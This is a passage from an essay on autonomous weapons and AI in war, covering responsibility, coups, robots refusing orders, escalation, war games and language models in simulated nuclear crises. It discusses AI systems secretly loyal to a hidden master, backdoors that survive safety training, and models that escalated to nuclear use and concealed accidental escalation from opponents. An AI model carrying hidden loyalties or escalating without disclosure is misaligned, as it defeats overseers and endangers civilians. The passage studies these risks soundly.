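Commanders could also accept responsibility in advance. Oimann describes a proposal by the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens for a "blank check", in which an informed officer agrees to answer for whatever the robot does. Freely given consent removes much of the unfairness that worried Sparrow. A lieutenant who must sign or lose a promotion has hardly consented, so the senior officer who approves the weapon should be the one to sign. Consent may justify dismissing that officer, but it is a poor reason to imprison someone who was neither malicious nor negligent.

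Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that not every wrongful death needs a culprit. They reject the comparison with child soldiers because Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is clearly responsible for their killings. Anyone who arms an unfit robot is responsible in the same way. They compare a fit robot to a bridge. If engineers build a bridge to the required standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money. A robot could likewise have a permitted error rate, such as one civilian attacked for every 100 combatants.

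They attach two conditions. The robots must put the enemy's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. If a government meets both conditions, the most convincing answer to the hard case is that nobody deserves punishment for the four deaths, though the state should still explain them and compensate the families. The weakness of this answer is that a foreign government sets the rate, and the enemy's civilians have no say in the risk it imposes on them, whereas people who cross a bridge can usually vote for the government that regulates it. Independent checks on the error rate would protect those civilians more than finding an officer to punish.

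Human armies also leave many killings unpunished. American soldiers murdered hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. A court martial convicted one of them, Lieutenant William Calley, who spent about three and a half years in custody, mostly under house arrest.

### Soldiers who refuse

My Lai also shows that a disobedient soldier can protect civilians. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between American troops and the villagers he was trying to rescue, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers.

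Refusal matters most when rulers turn an army on their own people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted the elite Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed on the third day. Refusal does not always work, though. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, so the Communist Party removed him and found commanders who would obey. Their soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Even so, a ruler who depends on soldiers has to persuade many of them, any of whom might refuse.

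A ruler does not have to persuade an obedient robot to follow orders. Human Rights Watch (2012) warned that autocrats could direct robots against their own people. Its later report, *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro's argument that the threat of automated violence could keep a tyrant in power even if the tyrant rarely used it.

Obedience can also protect a democracy. In many coups, soldiers have followed their generals against an elected government, and robots that took orders only from that government would not join in. Such a force would therefore reduce the danger from disloyal officers but increase the danger from the few people who control it.

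### Coups with robot forces

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought analysed this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. Their starting point is that a coup has always needed many helpers, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries. If machines can do that work, the helpers lose their power to prevent the coup by refusing. Davidson and colleagues describe three routes:

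- **Open loyalty.** A head of government or military commander replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI developer builds systems that pass security tests but serve a hidden master. Military robots could behave normally until the day of the coup.
- **Exclusive access.** A few insiders keep the best AI for themselves and use its abilities in planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power.

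Robots cannot yet replace the helpers, because they still depend on human drivers and mechanics. But Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out of the way, so a modest robot force in the capital could be dangerous long before robots replace most soldiers. Secret loyalty is also technically plausible. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that they had trained language models to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, and that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

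The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the need for many people's cooperation. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Outside experts should inspect models, training data and code for secret loyalties, and strong computer security should prevent insiders from tampering with them. Developers should share their most capable systems with several independent institutions. Armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

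Buying robots from several suppliers helps guard against secret loyalties, since a traitor in one company would control only some of the robots. It does not stop a president who lawfully commands them all. Only divided command addresses that threat, and it slows an army down in war. A country could limit this delay by dividing command only at home, for instance by requiring codes from both the government and a court before armed robots could operate in its own cities.

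### The cost of a robot that can say no

A robot that always obeys will carry out criminal orders, but a robot that can refuse them must judge orders for itself and sometimes disobey its commander, which makes it harder to control. A faulty or hacked robot might refuse lawful orders during a battle.

Mistaken refusals could easily outnumber justified ones. Suppose one order in 10,000 is illegal, and the robot recognises every illegal order but wrongly refuses 1 percent of lawful ones. Over 10,000 orders, it would correctly refuse one and wrongly refuse about 100. Officers would soon demand a way to override it. If the officer who gave the order can also override the refusal, an officer who gives an illegal order can force the robot to carry it out.

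A better design would let the robot refuse only by holding its fire, and would let only someone outside the officer's chain of command, such as a military judge, override the refusal. A robot that does nothing is much safer than one that imitates Thompson and aims at its own side. Waiting for an override would be unacceptable for a ship's gun facing a missile, but it does far less harm when the order is to fire on a crowd, which is also when refusal is most valuable.

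Somebody still has to write the rules for when a robot refuses an order. If the government writes them, a ruler planning a coup can change them with a software update. If the supplier writes them, it gains the kind of veto that the Pentagon rejected in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Arkin's case for robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. Several of the reasons he gives in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* concern emotion. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. It feels no anger or desire for revenge. It also need not suffer from scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to ignore facts that contradict what they expect. Arkin believes this tendency contributed to the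 Vincennes disaster.

His other reasons are that robots could carry sensors that see through walls and could combine data from many sources faster than any person. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record and report their crimes, and its presence alone might deter some crimes.

Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, not ideal ones. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians, and 17 percent agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels.

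The survey shows that soldiers often fall short, but it cannot show how many unlawful killings robots would prevent. "Mistreated" meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. The survey also did not cover killings that leaders order as policy. Arkin himself lists ethnic cleansing, punishment and strategic advantage among the reasons armies kill civilians. He replies that such thinking is alien to AI, but a commander can do the thinking and a robot can carry out the order without hatred. His case is therefore much stronger for crimes of panic and rage than for planned massacres, unless the robot can refuse an order.

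Arkin also cites the military historian S.L.A. Marshall's claim that only 15 percent of American soldiers interviewed after Second World War battles had fired at the enemy. Historians have since questioned whether Marshall had the data to support it. Any reluctance to kill makes people worse fighters, as Arkin says, but it also protects civilians.

Arkin's later writing is more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he describes his own prototype, tested only in simulation, as "baby-steps" and admits that recognising wounded or surrendering people remains unsolved. He wants a human always to bear responsibility, and he supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards. He would first use robots for narrow tasks in wars between states, working alongside soldiers. But he thinks there might be a moral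 duty to use them if they proved better than people at sparing civilians.

Bonnie Docherty, a leading campaigner for a treaty, concedes that soldiers and police often violate human rights "egregiously". In the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, she argues that machines would be worse because they cannot understand the consequences of their actions. This does not answer Arkin, because a machine could kill fewer civilians without understanding death. Resolving the disagreement requires measuring whether machines or humans kill more civilians.

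### What evidence would settle it

The right measure is how often robots and soldiers unlawfully kill civilians or surrendering enemies on similar missions. The comparison should include remotely controlled robots. Their operators are not in physical danger, so remote control already provides some of the benefits that Arkin expects from autonomy. If autonomous robots did better than frightened infantry but no better than remote operators, there would be no humanitarian reason to remove the operator.

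If unlawful killings are rare, it takes many trials to show that robots commit fewer of them than soldiers do. Suppose soldiers kill unlawfully in one engagement out of 1,000. Robots would need about 3,000 comparable engagements with no unlawful killings to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate is lower (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). If one unlawful killing occurred, they would need about 4,700. Exercises can supply some of these trials, but they cannot fully reproduce families running from real gunfire or enemies who fake a surrender.

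Armies could collect evidence without arming the software. The software could analyze the same video that a remote operator sees and record when it would have fired. Independent investigators could then compare both sets of decisions with what was there. No armed force is publicly known to have completed such a comparison. Even a good result would cover only the rate of unlawful killings per engagement. If robots halved that rate but an army attacked three times as often because its own soldiers were safe, unlawful killings would rise by half.

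### The dignity objection

Some people would object to killing by machine even if robots made fewer mistakes. Human Rights Watch argues in its 2025 report that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes, and that its algorithms reduce people to data points. Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and respect* that people owe soldiers respect even when trying to kill them, and that robots fail to convey that respect, or convey contempt.

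*Robots and Respect* (2016), a response in the same journal, argues that the difference between robots and accepted weapons is an illusion. Artillery supports this view, since a gun crew that shells a map coordinate never sees the people it kills, yet few opponents of robots want to ban artillery. It is also not obvious that being killed by a soldier who hates you is more dignified than being killed by a robot. Opponents of robots can answer that the gunners at least chose what to hit, while a robot sent to hunt for a type of target makes that choice itself.

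If Arkin is right, acting on the dignity objection would lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and robots would kill 50. Banning the robots for dignity alone would mean accepting 50 more deaths, and those people had dignity too. But where robots would save no lives, the objection is a good reason to leave the decision to a person. It is strongest in policing, where someone facing an officer can explain, plead or give up. According to Human Rights Watch, the UN Human Rights Committee has concluded that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against people at an assembly.

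## How autonomous forces could start or widen a war

Robots could start or widen a war by reacting too quickly, sending confusing signals or making force easier to use. If a robot wrongly kills someone, a rival government may retaliate within minutes, long before the army that deployed the robot finishes an investigation that can take months. Robots could also calm a crisis, because governments have often chosen not to retaliate for the loss of a drone when they probably would have for the loss of a pilot.

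### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when leaders knowingly choose it. Suppose a coastal state loses ten patrol drones to missiles over a disputed strait. Its leaders order a drone swarm to destroy the radar that guided the missiles, knowing that this will widen the fight. Robots make the order easier to give, since no pilot can be killed or captured.

Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders act deliberately but don't foresee how their rival will interpret the act. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, Laird (2020) imagines a war in the Baltics around 2030. NATO sends swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast, to help drive out a Russian invasion force. NATO regards this as an ordinary conventional attack. But Russia's nuclear forces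 depend on some of the same networks, so Moscow may conclude that NATO is trying to disarm it, and use nuclear weapons while it still can.

Accidental escalation starts with an act nobody chose. Suppose two navies patrol the same waters with armed robot boats. One boat malfunctions, mistakes a fishing crew's flare for a missile launch and fires. The other navy's boats return fire under their standing orders, and both governments learn about the battle after it has begun.

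Better testing might have prevented the battle between the boats. It would do nothing about Kaliningrad, where every machine works as designed.

### How robots could make a crisis harder to control

Leaders may lose control of a crisis when weapons act faster than governments can decide. Laird argues that leaders need time to exchange messages and consider diplomatic ways out. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case in which two states guard their borders with millions of drones and program "red lines" into them. Crossing one line triggers an automatic attack, which crosses a deeper line on the other side, and so on. Leaders who try to stop the exchange look weak to their own citizens. The scenario requires governments to give up almost all control over their forces, which none has done.

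Many robots act too slowly to start or widen a war before a person can intervene. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, notes that defences against cyberattacks must work at machine speed, while loitering munitions and supply robots usually leave time for a person to decide. Missile defence is also fast, but a system that only destroys incoming missiles gives the enemy little reason to retaliate.

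Robots also make it harder to tell what a rival intends. If a robot fires across a border, the country under fire has to guess whether the other government ordered the shot, a local commander chose the wrong setting, or the software failed. Machines can misread signals too. If a country reduces its attacks to show that it is ready to talk, a weapon programmed to exploit every opening may attack harder, as Laird points out. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that soldiers can follow a vague order to defend themselves without starting a war. He doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way.

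This uncertainty occasionally helps prevent escalation. A government whose robot has fired by mistake can blame the software and apologise, which gives its rival an excuse not to retaliate, though the excuse will not work many times.

Fast weapons may increase the pressure to strike first. Suppose a state would lose 40 units in a war it starts, 100 in a war its rival starts, and nothing if there is peace. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the probability that its rival attacks, so it does better to attack if it thinks that probability is above 40 percent. If swarms make surprise attacks more effective and reduce the loss from attacking first to 20, the threshold falls to 20 percent. The rival can make the same calculation, which deepens the security dilemma.

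Swarms could also reduce a state's incentive to strike early if they can survive a surprise attack. Such an attack might destroy 40 bombers at two airfields, but it would struggle to destroy thousands of small drones hidden in barns and trucks. Crisis stability therefore depends on both how fast the robots attack and how easily an enemy can destroy them.

The most dangerous first strike would be nuclear. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that, according to a group of specialists, better sensors and software could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. Autonomous drones might, for example, find mobile missile launchers, which survive by hiding. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb provides some reassuring evidence. It hit Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia retaliated with conventional missiles and drones.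 But Russia still had its nuclear submarines and land-based missiles, so the attack did not threaten its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Warning systems can cause a nuclear crisis without any attack. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, so he correctly reported a false alarm. Ariga (2026) writes in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* that a missile warning in Northeast Asia today would probably pass through several automated stages before reaching a person. Each stage speeds up the warning but gives hackers another target. Scharre accepts that good automation could give leaders more time to think, which would make a mistaken launch less likely.

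### A small overreaction, repeated

Two machines can escalate quickly even if each overreacts only slightly. Suppose side A attacks with a force of 1, and each side then answers with 1.2 times the force of the other's last move. This could happen without the programmers intending it, if each program is designed to match the last attack but overestimates its force by 20 percent.

If each reply is 20% stronger than the attack it answers, the thirteenth reply is 10.7 times as strong as the first attack (1.2¹³ ≈ 10.7). Reaching that point takes 2 minutes and 10 seconds at ten seconds per reply, or 78 hours at six hours per reply. Governments can find out who fired first and talk to each other in three days, but a minister may not even have reached a secure telephone in two minutes.

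In the table below, B always replies within ten seconds with 1.2 times the force of A's last move. Only A's rule changes.

| A's rule | Force of the 13th reply | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Same as B's | 10.7 | 2 minutes |
| Same, but never use a force above 3 | 3.6 | 2 minutes |
| Same, but wait ten minutes before each reply | 10.7 | 61 minutes |
| A person takes ten minutes and matches B's last move | 3.6 | 61 minutes |
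| A person takes ten minutes and uses 0.8 times B's last move | 0.9 | 61 minutes |

The cap on A stops the growth even though B has no cap, because B responds to what A does. The fighting still continues at 3 and 3.6. The delay changes only the timing, so it helps only if someone uses the hour to stop the exchange.

If a person on side A matches each blow exactly, the escalation slows but doesn't end, because B still adds 20 percent every time. The blows get smaller over time only if the two sides' multipliers multiply to less than 1, so against B's 1.2, A has to answer with less than 0.83 times the last blow. A tired officer who approves whatever the software proposes leaves A's multiplier at 1.2 and only adds delay.

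A real enemy might exploit such restraint, for instance by attacking with a force of 5 once it knew that A would never use more than 3. Even so, one-sided precautions can be worthwhile. In a tabletop game about drones and robot ships, run by two American research organisations, CNAS and the Hoover Institution, the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such machines even if China rejected the rules, or agreed to them and then broke them (Breaking Defense, 2024).

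### The flash crash of 2010

Scharre compares this kind of spiral to a flash crash, a sudden fall in prices driven by trading programs. He warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that a "flash war" would be far worse.

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 percent, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC and SEC, describes how one investor was using a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price.

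High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. The contracts' price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes, according to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010). An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

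The crash supports the claim that programs following simple rules can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted. As a model of war, it has several faults:

- **Nobody can pause both armies.** The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes automatic "circuit breakers" that would restrict military AI when fighting passes a set intensity. But each army would have to install its own, and an enemy that knew the threshold could cross it on purpose to disable the other side's weapons. A breaker that stopped attacks and left missile defence running would be safer.
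- **Nobody can reverse deaths.** After the crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices.
- **War has no bargain hunters.** When shares become very cheap, investors can profit by buying them, which pushes the price back up. Few people profit by making the first concession in a war.
- **Weapons have to travel.** A drone flying at 25 metres per second needs 40 minutes to cover 60 kilometres, and launchers run out of ammunition. This makes a flash war less likely than a flash crash.

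A fight between computer networks, or between robot ships already within range of each other, comes closest to the market's speed. A war between two robot armies would be slower, but might still leave too little time for diplomacy.

### RAND's war game with thinking machines

The American research organisation RAND explored machine-speed escalation in a war game, which Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). They set it in a future East Asia dominated by China, with the United States, Japan and South Korea trying to balance Chinese power. All sides had AI and autonomous systems, and the players could choose how much autonomy to give their machines. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation summarises the main moves:

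1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, with little effect.
2. The United States and Japan held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
3. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
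4. China began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The allies sent forces to hunt submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory, and the game ended with the Americans considering an attack on Chinese carriers.

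RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves better supports two other explanations: the Americans misunderstood a blockade that a machine had designed, and China probably thought it could safely attack uncrewed ships and aircraft. The allies sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour was unacceptable, which looks like deliberate escalation. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalled that the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

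Some players switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve. This is like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. It may frighten the other driver into swerving, but if it doesn't, a crash is harder to avoid.

RAND also compared different mixtures of people and machines. Escalation was least likely, and mistakes did the least harm, when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting. The risk was greatest when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. The United States and Japan came closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. But China kept the initiative while the allies mostly reacted, so an army that wants to win may be tempted by the more dangerous arrangement.

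A single game cannot show whether the same players would have escalated less with crewed ships and aircraft. China also began with an aggressive aim, which might have led to fighting whatever weapons were used. The study, which RAND called exploratory, helps identify what could go wrong but is weaker evidence of how often it would.

Later games tested the effect of AI more systematically. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, people with at least ten years' experience in national security played crisis games in early 2023. The researchers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, and this had no observable effect on their strategies. People made the decisions in these games, unlike in other experiments where language models chose the moves. The result suggests that merely knowing a rival uses AI doesn't cause panic, but it gives little evidence of how players would act if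 they had to respond to a machine attack in seconds.

### Lin-Greenberg's war games

The best experimental evidence that uncrewed systems can calm a crisis comes from Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan an American response to the same crisis. A fictional country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Only the aircraft varied between teams. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, and three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

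None of the four drone teams proposed military strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. One player said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew proposed strikes, and an officer on one of them said, "The gloves are off." If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance (about 3 percent) that the three teams proposing strikes would be exactly the three that lost crews.

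The drone teams still worried that Katunia would see inaction as weakness. They wanted to prevent another attack, but most thought an airstrike might kill Katunians and provoke a larger response.

Lin-Greenberg checked the result with a survey of 158 US military officers. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths do not fully explain the difference. Price might explain some of it, since an MC-12 costs $17 million and a Predator about $4 million, but the teams that lost the MC-12 talked about its crew, not money.

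These games did not test autonomous weapons. A person controlled the drone, and people had half an hour to choose the response. Katunia was scripted and could not strike back, and all the players represented one country. Lin-Greenberg also warns that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, particularly from a country with few drones. In another of his games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected no retaliation, so one side's restraint can encourage the other to attack.

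### Drones in real crises

Several real shoot-downs fit the same pattern. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. In November, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two cases are unusually similar, although Russia was already fighting in Syria and had other reasons to bomb the rebels.

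In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone worth about $130 million. The World (2022) attributes the absence of a wider war to the drone having no crew on board. Donald Trump said that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The United States replied with a cyberattack, but Trump had come close to ordering airstrikes. He said he called them off after hearing that about 150 people might die. A less cautious president, or an automatic rule for retaliation, might have started a battle over the drone.

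The death of a crew does not always lead to military strikes. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, killing 31 people. The United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack.

Countries are also more willing to attack drones than crewed aircraft. When Russian drones entered NATO airspace in 2025, NATO members typically tried to shoot them down, but when three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft only intercepted them (MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*). CNAS (2024) describes a Russian fighter that flew in front of an American drone and dumped fuel, which would have violated a US-Russian agreement on preventing incidents at sea if the drone had carried a crew.

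The calming effect seems to disappear when a drone kills people. Leaders apparently care much more about whether people died than about whether the weapon had a pilot. In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan. The United States responded by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

India and Pakistan used drones on an unprecedented scale in their May 2025 crisis to test air defences, hit sensitive sites and show resolve, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Strategic Use of Drones in Pakistan–India Irregular Warfare*. The fighting ended after four days, so drones may have offered a milder option than air raids, but they also gave both countries new ways to attack each other. Both countries also used missiles and crewed aircraft, and nobody can tell from this one crisis whether it would have been smaller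 without drones.

### Fewer casualties and more frequent force

Governments may start more fights if their own soldiers are safe, and about 100 countries now have military drones. Lin-Greenberg cites research showing that American officials and the public support sending drones more readily than crewed aircraft. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he argues that drones add rungs to the "escalation ladder", giving leaders more options between doing nothing and going to war. He calls the danger a moral hazard because leaders who expect few losses from a drone mission may take more risks.

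Whether this increases the risk of war depends on how many incidents occur and how likely each is to grow. Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with an independent 2 percent chance of starting a war. The yearly risk of war is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent. If drones triple the number of incidents and halve each one's chance of starting a war, the yearly risk rises to 26 percent. If they cut that chance to a quarter, the yearly risk falls to 14 percent. The war games show that losing a drone is less dangerous than losing a crew, but they don't show whether the difference is large enough to offset more incidents.

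Robots could also make wars longer. A government that loses only machines faces less pressure at home to make peace, as long as its factories can replace them. Scharre believes that, for political reasons, people will still have to suffer and die before wars end. If he is right, an army that cannot win by destroying robots will attack the enemy's soldiers, power stations or cities, and the war will lose any restraint it gained from replacing soldiers with machines.

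The evidence that states respond with restraint comes mainly from cases where an attack destroyed a machine, killed nobody and left people time to choose a response. Robots are more likely to widen a war when software chooses the response, when the targets include people or nuclear forces, or when a rival cannot tell who ordered the attack. Remote-controlled patrol drones over a disputed sea meet most of the conditions for restraint. Letting the same drones return fire automatically would remove the time to choose a response, and they could kill people before either government had made a decision.

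## What language models did in simulated crises

A language model could influence a crisis by recommending how to respond to an attack. Researchers test what it might recommend by having models play leaders or advisers in invented crises. In the best-known study, published in February 2026, at least one side threatened or used nuclear weapons in every game. In a larger test that August, eight models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of answers. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the tests.

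### How such a study works

A researcher gives a model a written role, such as president of a nuclear-armed state, and describes the crisis, the forces on each side and what the country could lose. The model picks an action from a list that may range from surrender to nuclear war. A program calculates the consequences, adds both sides' moves to the record and prompts the model for its next decision. Each action has a severity score, so the researcher can compare how far and how fast different models escalate.

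Such a list is called an escalation ladder. The best-known one, published by the American Herman Kahn in 1965, has 44 rungs. Some studies ask the model for a single decision instead of running many turns. This makes it easy to repeat the question thousands of times, but no opponent reacts to the model's choice.

### The 2024 studies

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, the roles of military and foreign-policy decision-makers. Another program worked out the results of their trade talks, cyberattacks and invasions. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. A Stanford HAI policy brief on the experiments cites a 2021 study of older software, in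 which heavily automated war games were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a game about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The 214 experts, divided into 48 teams, advised an American president. Halfway through, a new AI weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. The game had no nuclear options. The researchers then asked three OpenAI models to simulate such teams.

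The oldest model, GPT-3.5, chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable GPT-4 matched the experts on only 10 actions, and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick out targets. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices, which is a good reason not to use such models as stand-ins for particular people.

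### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy, ran much longer games with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself. The models led two invented superpowers, one with more nuclear warheads and the other with a much larger army.

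On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Claude usually did what it had announced at low levels of escalation, but 60 percent of its most severe actions went further than it had announced.

The ladder had 30 actions, with values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models received descriptions of the actions but not their values. Nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, began at 125. The first nuclear strike on a military target was at 450.

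| Level reached | All games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | Three times | 0% | 7% | 14% |

News reports often quoted the 95 percent without explaining what level of nuclear action it covered. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported it as the share of games with nuclear use. The press release from King's College London, Payne's university, gave separate figures of 95 percent for tactical use and 76 percent for strategic threats. Those figures match Payne's paper, but the 95 percent may be too high because he appears to count every action valued at 450 or more, including those at 850 and 950, which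 only threaten a strike on cities.

Such actions also occurred in a much smaller share of decisions than of games. Excluding final turns, models made 28 choices at 450 or above. Even if both sides had made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 decisions, or 11 percent.

### Accidents, deadlines and concessions

Two of the three strategic nuclear wars resulted from accidents that Payne had built into the game. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three rungs higher. Only the model that had made the move learned that it was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although Payne had prompted them to consider doing so.

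GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, and the program's simulated accidents raised both to 1,000, which is strategic war. Any accident from 950 has that result. From 725, it takes a jump of three rungs, which has at most a 5 percent chance if all three sizes of jump are equally likely. Payne writes that "both Gemini and GPT proved willing to reach 1000", but only Gemini chose it. Both GPT-5.2 games ended on the turn of the accident, so the model had no chance to explain or back down.

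Deadlines coincided with the largest change in behaviour. Nine games were open-ended, with up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation level was 175, at which a state moves tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, its median peak was 900 and it won six of eight games. It reached the tactical level in every game with a deadline and in 17 percent of those without one. On the last turn of a game it was losing, it reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude, by contrast, won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

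Time pressure may not have caused this, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, often with higher stakes. In one, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, defeat meant the destruction of the regime, and his briefing included the words "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. Running the same crisis with and without a deadline would isolate the effect of time pressure.

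The ladder offered eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when losing. The mildest action the models took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they chose in 6.9 percent of decisions. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent moved to a lower level on the next turn only a quarter of the time.

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. His game's rules and briefings suggest a simpler explanation, which is that even a human player trying to win would have little reason to concede. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Fighting wore down both armies, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. In several briefings, Payne also warned that backing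 down would lead to further defeats.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked many more questions but did not include an opponent that reacted. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 were about escalation in a crisis, and 25 each were about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences. Four American and four Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

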